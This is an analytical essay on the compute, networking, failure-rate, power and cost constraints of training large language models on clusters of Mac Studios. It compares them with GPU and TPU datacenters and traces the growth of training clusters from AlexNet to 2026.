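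The model simplifies training by counting only the large matrix multiplications and assuming that every expert gets an equal share of the tokens. It also assumes 20 training tokens per parameter and eight-GPU servers connected by InfiniBand. The batch starts at about four million tokens for a run the size of GPT-3 and grows with the sixth root of the training compute, so a run with a million times the compute has a batch only ten times as large.

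Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that H100 clusters can scale to training runs of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for ordinary models before utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. Utilisation falls because the matrix multiplications become so small that moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. The limit for mixture-of-experts models is higher, at about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. For ordinary models, the older A100 has a slightly higher limit than the H100, because NVIDIA increased the H100's arithmetic speed more than its memory and network speeds.

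A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months would take about 6.5 million H100s at 40% utilisation. Developers can go past this limit by buying more hardware and accepting lower efficiency, but latency sets a harder limit. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains the calculation. Each of a model's *L* layers needs at least two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one after another. If each takes at least a time *t*, including the exchange between chips, then the whole run takes at least

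4*Lt* × *D*/*B*

where *D*/*B* is the number of steps. With a delay of nine microseconds, 120 layers and batches of four million tokens, the largest model that could finish in three months has about 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take around 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding GPUs can't raise this limit, since it would apply even if the arithmetic took no time.

The estimate of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP now looks low, mainly because batches have grown faster than its batch-size formula predicts. For an ordinary language model with DeepSeek-V3's training compute, that formula gives a batch of about six million tokens, or 35 million after adjusting for the experts. DeepSeek used 63 million, and NVIDIA has since tested 100 million. In the simplified version of the estimate's model, the limit rises with the square of the batch size, so doubling the batch allows a run four times as large. When Epoch AI replaced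 the original batch assumption with the growth that Zhang and colleagues measured, efficiency began to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Hardware has also improved. The published model includes no chip newer than the H100, and its fast links join only eight GPUs, while NVIDIA's current racks join 72. In a hypothetical version with fast links between all the H100s in a cluster, the limit for ordinary models rose to 4 × 10²⁹. A 72-GPU rack provides fast links between only some of a cluster's chips, and those chips are faster than H100s, so they need more data per second to run at full speed.

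No training run has come close enough to test these numbers. GPT-6 Astra's is estimated at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, about a twentieth of the original limit. A run could soon come much closer. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have the computing power for 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Over three months, that would be about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

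### The latency limit on Macs

The same formula gives a minimum training time for Macs. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and needs 235,000 steps, and Huang and colleagues measured a latency of about 20 microseconds over Thunderbolt. Together these give

4 × 61 × 0.00002 × 235,000 ≈ 1,150 seconds

or about 20 minutes for the whole run. Latency over Thunderbolt is therefore no obstacle to a run that would take four Macs 530 years.

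In practice the minimum would be longer. Feng and colleagues found that an M2 Ultra takes about 0.15 milliseconds to start a program on its GPU. If every multiplication also had to wait that long, the total would be 2.7 hours. Macs in a warehouse would also have to communicate over Ethernet, which has a latency of about 0.21 milliseconds. That would make the total 3.4 hours, not counting the GPU delay.

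The formula also leaves out the extra time an exchange takes when more machines take part. In a ring of 78 Macs, each all-reduce takes 154 rounds of messages, one after another. At Ethernet latency, those rounds would add about 22 days to the run. A network with switches could use a faster pattern than a ring. But each Mac would still have to receive 28 GB at each step, which would take 63 days over the same 235,000 steps, so bandwidth would be a bigger problem than latency.

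### GPT-4 on graphics cards from 2012

One simulation seems to contradict the case against a warehouse of Macs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* uses Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model to estimate how large a training run developers could have done with the GTX 580, a consumer graphics card with 3 GB of memory. Researchers used two of these cards in 2012 to train AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model. In the simulation, 16 million GTX 580s could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in three months with little loss of efficiency.

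At about $300 each, the cards would have cost around $5 billion. They would have supported a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. At the same efficiency, a run the size of GPT-4 would have needed about 3.4 million cards costing $1 billion, or 2.5 times the roughly $400 million that Epoch AI estimates for the GPUs that trained GPT-4. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* gives a cost difference of roughly ten times because it compares the larger run with GPT-4.

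The 16 million GTX 580 cards in Epoch AI's simulation had a much better network for their speed than 1.2 million Macs would. The simulation therefore doesn't show that the Macs could work together, even though there are far fewer of them and an M5 Ultra is about 77 times as fast as a GTX 580. Epoch AI assumed groups of eight cards, with 8 GB/s per card inside a group and 1 GB/s per card between groups. These figures count data in both directions, so each card could send 0.5 GB/s to other groups while receiving the same amount. Epoch AI also assumed a latency of five microseconds, which it describes as a guess.

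To keep the same balance between arithmetic and communication, each Mac would need about 39 GB/s in each direction to the rest of the cluster, about 30 times the speed of its Ethernet port. That is close to the 50 GB/s that InfiniBand provides for each H100. Within its group of eight, each Mac would need about 310 GB/s, more than five times the combined nominal speed of its six Thunderbolt ports.

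The simulation therefore suggests only that millions of slow chips could train a large model if their network were fast enough to keep up with their arithmetic. Macs don't have such a network. The $5 billion covers the cards but not the network or electricity, and the simulation assumes that none of the 16 million cards fails.

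## Failures, electricity and cost at the scale of thousands of machines

If the 16 million graphics cards in that simulation had failed as often as the H100s that Meta used in 2024, a failure would have stopped the run about every 11 seconds. Large training runs are normally synchronous, so every machine must finish its part of a gradient step before any can start the next. When one fails, the sum of the gradients is incomplete and the others have to wait.

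When one machine fails, the others usually can't continue without it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) explains that communication software typically fixes the list of machines when it starts, so after a failure every machine has to restart and reconnect. Training then resumes from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and optimizer state, and the work done since that copy is lost.

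A slow machine is harder to spot than a failed one. Suppose one Mac in 10,000 is running at half speed at any moment, perhaps because it has overheated. A cluster of 7,800 Macs would contain at least one slow Mac 54% of the time, and would then train at close to half speed. A cluster of 1.2 million would always contain about 120 of them. *Mycroft* (2025) describes exchanges between GPUs that get stuck without any error message, leaving the cluster idle until someone notices.

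### How often large runs stop

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the training run for Llama 3.1 405B stopped 466 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for maintenance and changes to the run, and the other 419 were unexpected, one every 3.1 hours on average. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected stops, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. (The paper's share for faulty GPUs is 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%.) Automatic systems handled all but three of the stops, and the cluster spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

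Dividing the stops among the GPUs gives

16,384 × 54 / 419 ≈ 2,110 days

or one unexpected stop per GPU every 5.8 years. This includes each GPU's share of the failures in servers, cables and software. If each of *N* machines causes a stop every *M* days on average, the cluster stops every *M*/*N* days. The table applies Meta's rate to the clusters from earlier sections.

| Cluster | Average time between stops |
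|---|---|
| 4 Macs | 1.4 years |
| 7,800 Macs | 6.5 hours |
| 58,000 B300s | 52 minutes |
| 146,000 H100s | 21 minutes |
| 1.2 million Macs | 2.5 minutes |

The last three clusters could all do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Failures would interrupt the run most often on the Macs because it takes so many of them to do the same arithmetic.

Failure rates vary a good deal between clusters. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week on 480 GPUs, or roughly one incident per GPU every nine years. Salpekar and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a later run on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that is one per GPU every 9.5 years, a clear improvement on 2024. But with 100,000 GPUs, they report a failure every 18 minutes, or one per GPU every 3.4 years. The larger cluster spans several buildings and has a more complex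 network, which may explain part of the difference.

Nobody seems to have published a similar log for Macs. A Mac Studio has none of the stacked memory that caused many of Meta's stops, and it might fail less often than an H100. But a cluster of 1.2 million Macs would stop more often than Meta's did unless each Mac averaged about 420 years between failures.

### Saving progress and restarting

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost in a failure but takes more time away from training. If training pauses for a time *c* at each save, the saves are *τ* apart and failures come every *T* on average, the share of time lost is about

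*c*/*τ* + *τ*/(2*T*)

The second term accounts for the work destroyed by a failure, which is half an interval's worth on average. The loss is smallest when *τ* = √(2*cT*), where it equals √(2*c*/*T*). With a one-minute pause and a failure every 3.1 hours, the best interval is 19 minutes and the loss is about 10%. With a failure every 2.5 minutes, the same pause would raise the loss to nearly 90%. Cutting the pause to one second would reduce it to about 11%.

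GPU clusters often can't save that quickly. *FFTrainer* (2025) attributes infrequent checkpoints to their size and to storage networks that are slower than training networks. A cluster of 7,800 Macs could save quickly because DeepSeek-V3's 8.1 TB of training state comes to about 1 GB per Mac, which each Mac could copy to a neighbour over Ethernet in about a second.

Restarting takes longer because the operators have to find the broken machine, replace it, reconnect all the others and load the checkpoint. Spare machines make the replacement faster. The K2 team kept four spare servers alongside the 60 in use. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps spares switched on and ready. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, this made recovery up to 10.87 times as fast, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). Over three months, the company's system detected 38,236 failures with clear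 symptoms and 5,948 without, yet one job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time training.

Reconnecting GPUs after a failure takes longer in larger clusters. Even with its own version of NVIDIA's communication software, Meta needed 17 seconds to connect 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds to connect 98,000. The first gradient step after a restart can also take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. Salpekar and colleagues found that full recovery took up to 10 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. With a failure every 18 minutes, that left as little as 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

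Their solution divides the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, and each group holds a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, while the others keep training with a slightly smaller batch. The returning group copies the current weights from the others and contributes a gradient of zero to the step it missed. After the all-reduce, every group has the same weights again. The method cut the pause from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent training to 80%. Tests on 256 GPUs showed no significant harm to the model, though the effect on a much larger run is less certain.

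With 7,800 Macs, failures would slow training only slightly, since even a 10-minute restart every 6.5 hours would take up less than 3% of the time. With 1.2 million Macs, a three-minute pause for each failure would leave little or no time for training, because the next failure would usually come before the pause was over. The larger cluster would need software that lets the healthy machines continue almost without interruption.

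### Errors that don't stop the run

Some faults produce a wrong number without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. For example, if a fault flips the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight of 0.01, the weight becomes about 3.4 × 10³⁶, and the next training steps spread the error through the model.

*LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that such corruption occurred every week or two while training Gemini. On Meta's 32,000-GPU run, corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers after investigations that took hours to days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Meta now looks for faulty servers by running exactly the same training on them several times and comparing the results.

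Error-correcting memory prevents some of this. It stores a few extra bits with each block of data, so it can typically repair one wrong bit and detect two, but it can't catch a chip's arithmetic mistakes. NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs have it. Apple listed it for the Intel Mac Pro, but the current Mac Studio's specifications don't mention it, so a buyer can't count on having it. The risk also grows with the amount of memory in use. Even with the minimum 96 GB each, 1.2 million M5 Ultras would have about ten times as much memory as 146,000 H100s.

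Data can also be lost or corrupted on its way between Macs. Apple's RDMA over Thunderbolt offers only "unreliable" connections, a standard term for links on which the hardware doesn't confirm delivery. Apple warns developers that a completed send means only that the data has left, and that it may not have arrived or may have arrived corrupted. The reliable connections in datacenter RDMA include integrity checks, as Huang and colleagues note. Software on the Macs could add checksums and resend damaged data, though this would take some processor time. Ordinary network traffic over Ethernet already has checksums and resending, so this weakness affects a few Macs on a desk more than a warehouse of them.

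### Managing Macs in bulk

A datacenter server usually contains a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, that lets staff restart the server or reinstall its software even after the main system has crashed. Apple offers a more limited tool, Lights Out Management, which can start, shut down or restart some desktop Macs over a local network. For clusters, Apple also advises switching off sleep, because Thunderbolt can't wake a sleeping Mac, and setting each machine to start automatically after a power cut.

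Geerling, who maintains widely used software for configuring Macs, found a cluster of four Macs harder to manage than Linux machines. He couldn't install a macOS upgrade from the command line over the network, so he had to click through it on each Mac using screen sharing. Companies with many Macs avoid this by using device-management software. Enabling RDMA is more awkward, because someone has to hold down each Mac's power button, enter recovery mode and type a command. At five minutes each, 7,800 Macs would take 650 hours, though a cluster that used only Ethernet could skip this step.

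The Mac Studio also has no rack mounts. Geerling put his on shelves, and had to hold each one in place while he reached around to the power button at the back. He doubted that the Thunderbolt plugs, which have no latch, would stay in reliably in many settings. Apple sold a rack version of the Mac Pro until it discontinued the whole line. Hosting companies such as MacStadium do keep large numbers of Macs in racks, but they rent them to software developers, who generally use each machine separately. The machines in a training run work together, so one loose cable could stop all of them.

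### Price and power for the same arithmetic

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest AI datacenters, had the computing power of about 1.02 million H100s on 1 November 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) estimates its capital cost at $31.2 billion and its power at 824 MW. That comes to about $31,000 and 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent.

Matching one H100's 16-bit speed takes about eight M5 Ultras. Daring Fireball's *Memory and Storage Configurations and Pricing for the New Mac Minis* (2026) lists the 80-core version with 96 GB of memory at $6,800, so eight cost $54,400. It would take ten of the 64-core version, at $5,500 each, for about the same total. The 512 GB option adds $15,500 to each machine, according to TechRadar, and pretraining on thousands of Macs would leave most of that memory unused.

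Power consumption is less certain. Apple rates the Mac Studio at a maximum of 480 watts, or 3.8 kW for eight, but real consumption may be well below that. Apple's *Mac Studio power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information* lists a maximum of 270 watts at the wall for the M3 Ultra. If the M5 Ultra drew the same, eight would use 2.2 kW. Weinbach (2025), in *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, measured a total of less than 450 watts for four M3 Ultras generating text, but a chip waiting for memory, as in text generation, uses less power than one doing arithmetic at full speed.

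The table compares the Macs with several sites from Epoch AI's list, per H100-equivalent.

| Hardware | Capital cost | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner (Google TPUs, for Anthropic) | $27,000 | 0.7 kW |
| Abilene (NVIDIA, for OpenAI) | $31,000 | 0.8 kW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon chips, for Anthropic) | $48,000 | 1.3 kW |
| Horinger (Huawei chips) | $79,000 | 2.1 kW |
| Eight M5 Ultras, 96 GB each | $54,000 | 2.2–3.8 kW |
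| Eight M5 Ultras, 512 GB each | $178,000 | 2.2–3.8 kW |

The figures for the Macs leave out the network, the building and the cooling, yet the Macs would still need a discount of more than 40% to match Abilene. The cheaper version isn't absurd on price alone, since Huawei's site in northern China costs more per unit of computing power. That is presumably because US export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy. But Huawei's chips come with a network designed for training.

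For the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 1.2 million Macs with 96 GB would cost about $8.2 billion. The same computing power at Abilene's cost would be about $4.6 billion. The Macs would draw 320–580 MW, compared with about 120 MW for the GPUs. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, 100 days of electricity would cost $60–110 million for the Macs and about $23 million for the GPUs, far less than the hardware in both cases. Power supply is still a serious constraint, because a site needs several hundred megawatts to run at all. Demand can also change suddenly. When Meta's 16,384 GPUs paused or resumed together, it could change by tens of megawatts in an instant. If the Mac cluster stopped, demand could fall by several hundred megawatts.

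Huang and colleagues reach a conclusion more favourable to Macs on the cost of fine-tuning. They price an M3 Ultra with 512 GB at $10,000 and a server of eight H100s at $300,000, or $37,500 per GPU. Four Macs cost slightly more than one H100's share of the server, and were slightly faster in their test. With 16-bit numbers, however, the H100 should be about six times as fast as the four Macs, and the price of the Macs has more than doubled since their estimate. For a small organisation, the stronger argument for using Macs is that it can buy a single one with 512 GB of memory, while a server with comparable GPU memory costs many times as much.

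### What Apple uses

Apple can get Macs at cost and write whatever software they need, but it has trained its own language models on Google's TPU chips. According to its 2024 paper on the models behind Apple Intelligence, it used 8,192 TPU v4 chips for the larger model, which runs on servers, and 2,048 TPU v5p chips for the smaller one, which runs on phones and Macs. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would build on Gemini, which Google also trains on TPUs.

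Apple uses its own chips in the servers that run its models, so it evidently knows how to operate them in a datacenter. Its choice of TPUs for training is good evidence that the Macs of 2024, whose GPUs had no matrix units, were less suitable for that work. It is weaker evidence about the M5 Ultra, which came out two years later. TPU installations also have a fast network between chips, which Mac Studios still lack.

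### Macs that someone already owns

The comparison changes if the Macs are already on people's desks. Weinbach argues that buying four Mac Studios to run a model for one person makes no financial sense, but that a company whose employees each have one could connect them to run a large model that they all share.

The same reasoning applies to small training runs. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for eight M5 Ultras costs about 30–60 cents an hour. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for one H800, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H100. Using Macs that would otherwise be idle is therefore cheaper than renting a GPU, as long as setting them up takes little staff time.

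Suppose a film studio has 200 M5 Ultras that nobody uses for 12 hours each night. At 40% utilisation, they could perform about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP a night, more than enough to train a model the size of GPT-2 on 30 billion tokens. Exchanging gradients over Ethernet would probably stretch the job to two or three nights. If an employee came in early and restarted a Mac, the job would be interrupted unless the software could continue without that machine.

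Training DeepSeek-V3 on the same 200 Macs would take 21 years, even if communication between them took no time. Finishing in 100 nights would require about 15,600 Macs, each with the top chip, on a network fast enough to keep them busy. Few organisations own close to that many. Pooling machines from many owners would mean connecting them over the internet.

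## How training clusters grew from two graphics cards to hundreds of thousands of chips

Until about 2018, researchers could train a leading model on graphics cards made for video games. The largest runs of 2026 use around 100,000 datacenter chips, and the largest sites hold several times that number.

### From AlexNet to GPT-6 Astra

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes how Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet on two GTX 580 graphics cards in five to six days. A variant of the model won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition competition. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

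Each card had only 3 GB of memory, too little for the whole model, so the team put half of each layer's artificial neurons on each card. The cards exchanged data only at certain layers, which the team chose so that communication took an acceptable share of the computing time. The cards could also read each other's memory without going through the computer's main memory, much as Macs now do over Thunderbolt. The run needed so little arithmetic that one M5 Ultra at 40% utilisation could repeat it in under nine hours.

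The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, could be trained on one server. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) reports that its larger translation model trained for 3.5 days on eight P100s, NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs at the time. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues measured 6.7 TFLOP/s per P100 on this model, or about 54 TFLOP/s for all eight. A single Mac Studio with an M5 Ultra would reach 49 TFLOP/s at 40% utilisation, so it could now train the 2017 model in about four days.

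The table shows how training runs grew after that.

| Year | Model | Chips | Duration | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 2 GTX 580s | 5–6 days | inside one computer |
| 2017 | Transformer (larger version) | 8 P100s | 3.5 days | inside one server |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | up to 10,000 V100s | about 2 weeks | fast network between servers |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (unconfirmed reports) | about 25,000 A100s | 90–100 days | not published |
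| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100s | about 70 days | NVLink, 400 Gb/s Ethernet |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 54 days | NVLink, InfiniBand |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | up to 200,000 H100s and H200s | not published | not published |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 100,000 Grace Blackwells | 2–4 months | NVLink in 72-GPU racks |

Several of these entries are estimates. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a history of neural networks in astronomy, gives 10,000 V100s for GPT-3's cluster, while OpenAI wrote in its paper only that it used part of a Microsoft cluster. OpenAI has never published the hardware for GPT-4. The reported figures match Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute if the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed, but Epoch AI probably based that estimate on the same reports. The durations for Llama 3.1 and GPT-6 Astra come from dividing their training compute by the likely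 speed of their chips.

The number of chips didn't rise steadily. Meta used fewer chips for Llama 3.1 than OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, yet did almost twice as much arithmetic, because Meta's H100s were about three times as fast as OpenAI's A100s. DeepSeek needed far fewer chips than either company because its model uses only 37 billion parameters for each token.

### When consumer cards dropped out

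Two language models from 2018 show the change, and *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) lists the hardware used to train both. ELMo, released early that year, trained for two weeks on three GTX 1080 gaming cards. Google released BERT that autumn and trained the smaller of its two versions for four days on 16 of its own TPU chips. NVIDIA later trained BERT in 3.3 days on 64 V100 GPUs.

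Training moved to more chips mainly for arithmetic speed. If Google's TPUs ran the smaller BERT as fast as Patterson and colleagues measured for the Transformer on second-generation TPUs, training it took about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Three GTX 1080s, with a peak of around 9 TFLOP/s each, would have needed nearly six months at 40% utilisation. Memory wasn't yet the obstacle, since the model's 110 million parameters need 1.8 GB of training state at 16 bytes each, and a GTX 1080 has 8 GB.

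Memory became an obstacle a year later with the largest GPT-2, whose training state takes up 24 GB. GPT-3 needed 2.8 TB, which would fill almost 90 V100s, even the 32 GB version. A model divided among that many chips also needs fast links between servers. By 2020, a consumer card fell short on arithmetic, memory and communication because the leading models had grown much faster than consumer hardware had improved.

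### A supercomputer made of Power Macs

In 2003, Virginia Tech built a supercomputer called System X from 1,100 Power Mac G5 desktops. It came third in that November's TOP500, the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, with 10.28 TFLOP/s, or 58% of its theoretical peak. The ranking uses a test in which all of a supercomputer's machines solve one very large set of equations together, so a good result depends on the network as well as the processors.

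The university connected the Macs mainly through InfiniBand rather than their built-in network ports, with Gigabit Ethernet as a secondary network (Virginia Tech, 2003). This version of InfiniBand carried 10 Gb/s, the same nominal speed as the Ethernet port on a current Mac Studio. But each Power Mac could perform at most 16 billion operations per second with 64-bit numbers. An M5 Ultra performs about 7,600 times as many with 16-bit numbers, so it would need a much faster network to spend the same share of its time computing.

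Ordinary air conditioning couldn't remove the Macs' heat, so Liebert supplied a special cooling system and designed custom racks. Srinidhi Varadarajan, one of the project's two founders, had written software that saved checkpoints and recovered from failures automatically. About 160 student volunteers helped, and the machine cost $5.2 million, according to Campus Technology's *Virginia Tech Earns International Honor for Supercomputer* (2004). The fastest supercomputers of the time often cost tens or hundreds of millions.

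The desktops lasted only a few months. They lacked error-correcting memory, which the university wanted for scientific work, according to its statement quoted in Everything Apple's *Virginia Tech calls original Power Mac Supercomputer Proof of Concept* (2004). In January 2004 the university took System X apart and began replacing the desktops with Xserves, Apple's rack servers, which had such memory. According to eWeek's *Virginia Tech Migrates Mac Supercomputer to Apples Xserve* (2004), Apple expected the new version to take up about a third of the rack space and use around 60% of the power. The university moved the InfiniBand cards to the new machines. Everything Apple guesses that the switch was planned from the start and that the desktops served mainly to set a benchmark.

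In 2008, Virginia Tech built another cluster, from 325 Mac Pros. *University partners with Apple and Mellanox for energy efficient 22.8 TFlop supercomputer* (2008) reports transfers of more than 3 GB/s with a latency of about one microsecond. The built-in Ethernet port on a 2026 Mac Studio carries less than half as much, and Huang and colleagues measured a latency of 21 microseconds over Thunderbolt. The 2008 cluster had the faster network because the Mac Pro had slots for InfiniBand cards. It still ranked only 280th in the TOP500, which lists its operating system as Linux, not macOS.

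### The growth of AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. To be included, a system needed chips suited to training large models and at least 1% of the speed of the fastest AI supercomputer at the time. The paper's growth estimates use the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating.

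The speed of these leading systems, measured with 16-bit numbers, grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. Each year, the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6, hardware costs grew by a factor of 1.9, and power requirements doubled.

The fastest system on each date shows how uneven this growth was.

| Date | Fastest known system | Chips | H100-equivalents |
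|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit (US government) | 28,000 | 3,500 |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight (China) | 108,000 | 6,000 |
| June 2022 | Frontier (US government) | 38,000 | 14,600 |
| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | 25,000 | 24,600 |
| March 2025 | Colossus (xAI) | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Meta's system had slightly fewer chips than Summit did five years earlier but was seven times as fast. Colossus then raised the record eightfold in nine months. From the first row to the last, speed grew about twofold a year, less than the 2.5-fold annual growth that Pilz and colleagues found for the top ten. Starting with Summit makes growth look slower because Summit was unusually large for its time.

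The early leaders were government machines for scientific research. Companies then overtook them because their best systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for those of governments and universities. Companies owned about 40% of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and 80% in 2025. By then, the fastest public system, El Capitan in California, had 22% of Colossus's speed. In 2003, Virginia Tech could build one of the world's leading general supercomputers for a few million dollars, but a university can no longer build one of the leading AI machines for that amount.

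The dataset has large gaps because companies have little reason to disclose their systems. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Calculating the growth rates requires finding only the largest machines, but missing a few of them could still change the results.

Pilz and colleagues calculated that if the trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have two million chips and perform 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, as much as 20 million H100s. Its hardware would cost about $200 billion and need 9 GW of power, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. They thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money but would have difficulty finding that much power in one place.

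Construction has so far gone faster than Pilz and colleagues projected. They expected a leading system in June 2026 to have 300,000 chips, equal to 500,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site of that name reached about 440,000 chips that month, equal to 1.11 million H100s. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed and Pilz and colleagues by their 16-bit speed, but the two methods give nearly the same result for these chips. More importantly, Epoch AI counts everything at a site, which may contain more than one supercomputer.

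### The largest sites since 2024

Epoch AI tracks AI datacenters using satellite images, building permits and company statements. It finds that the largest site's computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The table lists some of the sites that have been the largest.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Tennessee | 100,000 |
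| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus, Ohio | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1.11 million |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.48 million |

Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI ranked OpenAI's site in Abilene second, with 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Growth from 100,000 to 1.48 million in 27 months is also a doubling every seven months, so the newest figure fits the trend. The trend is uncertain because it rests on only ten record holders. When Epoch AI varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, yearly growth ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times.

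Growth may pause in 2027, because Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of the year. It had expected a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to help bring the record back to the trend at that point, but on 30 October 2026 it cut its projection for the site from 3.67 million H100-equivalents to 2.25 million.

### Chips at a site, chips in a run and H100-equivalents

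News reports often confuse the number of chips at a site, the number used in one training run, and the site's computing power in H100-equivalents. Abilene has the computing power of about a million H100s, but probably only some 400,000 chips. Its 302,400 B300 chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, provide about 764,000 H100-equivalents. The remaining 255,000 must come from other chips, probably about 100,000 of the slightly older Blackwell generation.

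A site is also rarely used for just one model. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about ten kilometres apart as one site, whether or not a network connects them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that a site can run many jobs at once or divide its machines among several users. Besides training, companies need chips for experiments and for answering users' requests.

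Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company systems consistently had about ten times the computing power that the largest training runs needed, assuming 40% utilisation. GPT-6 Astra fits a similar pattern, since its roughly 100,000 chips equal about 250,000 H100s, a sixth of what Colossus 2 now has. The number of chips used to train Grok 4 is unknown. xAI had 200,000 at Colossus 1 when it released the model, and if all of them had worked on it at 40% utilisation, the run would have taken about 73 days.

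Doing the arithmetic for Grok 4 in 100 days would take 1.2 million Macs. Together they would have about 150,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, less than the largest cluster, Colossus 1, had in early 2025. They would also need a network connecting far more chips than any AI site has. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading system won't reach 1.2 million chips until about 2029.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

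The training compute of the largest models has grown four to five times a year, faster than the speed of the leading AI supercomputers. Training runs have also become longer, which explains most of the difference. Training compute is

number of chips × sustained speed per chip × duration

so the growth rates multiply. Pilz and colleagues cite growth of 1.4 times a year in the duration of the largest runs. Combined with 1.6 for the number of chips and 1.6 for their speed, this gives about 3.6 times a year. The rest comes from counting the right machines. Companies do nearly all the largest runs, and if only their systems count, each at the shortest number format it supports, speed grew 3.0 times a year. Multiplied by 1.4, that gives 4.2, the growth that an earlier study found for the largest models between 2018 and 2024.

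Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-6 Astra shows a similar pattern over a longer period. The calculation assumes that OpenAI used all 10,000 V100s for GPT-3, and that GPT-6 Astra was trained with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 times |
| Sustained speed per chip | 26 TFLOP/s | 1,000 TFLOP/s | 38 times |
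| Duration | 14 days | 116 days | 8 times |
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ | about 10²⁷ | 3,200 times |

Faster chips contributed most. Their peak speed with 16-bit numbers rose 20-fold, from 125 to about 2,500 TFLOP/s, and utilisation roughly doubled, from 21% to an assumed 40%. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with 8-bit numbers instead, the chips ran up to twice as fast and the run took about half as long.

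In 16-bit arithmetic, the M5 Ultra, Apple's best desktop chip of 2026, has an estimated peak of 122 TFLOP/s, almost the same as the 125 TFLOP/s of the V100, NVIDIA's datacenter chip of 2017. 10,000 Mac Studios would therefore have roughly the arithmetic speed of GPT-3's cluster. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1, with its 200,000 chips, could have finished GPT-3's two-week run in under two hours.

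Runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. At 1.4 times a year, Pilz and colleagues note, the largest runs would last 16 months by 2030, longer than is worthwhile. Suppose a developer wants the most training compute by a fixed date, and the available clusters become *g* times as fast each year. Starting later leaves less time but provides a faster cluster. The best duration works out at

1/ln *g* years

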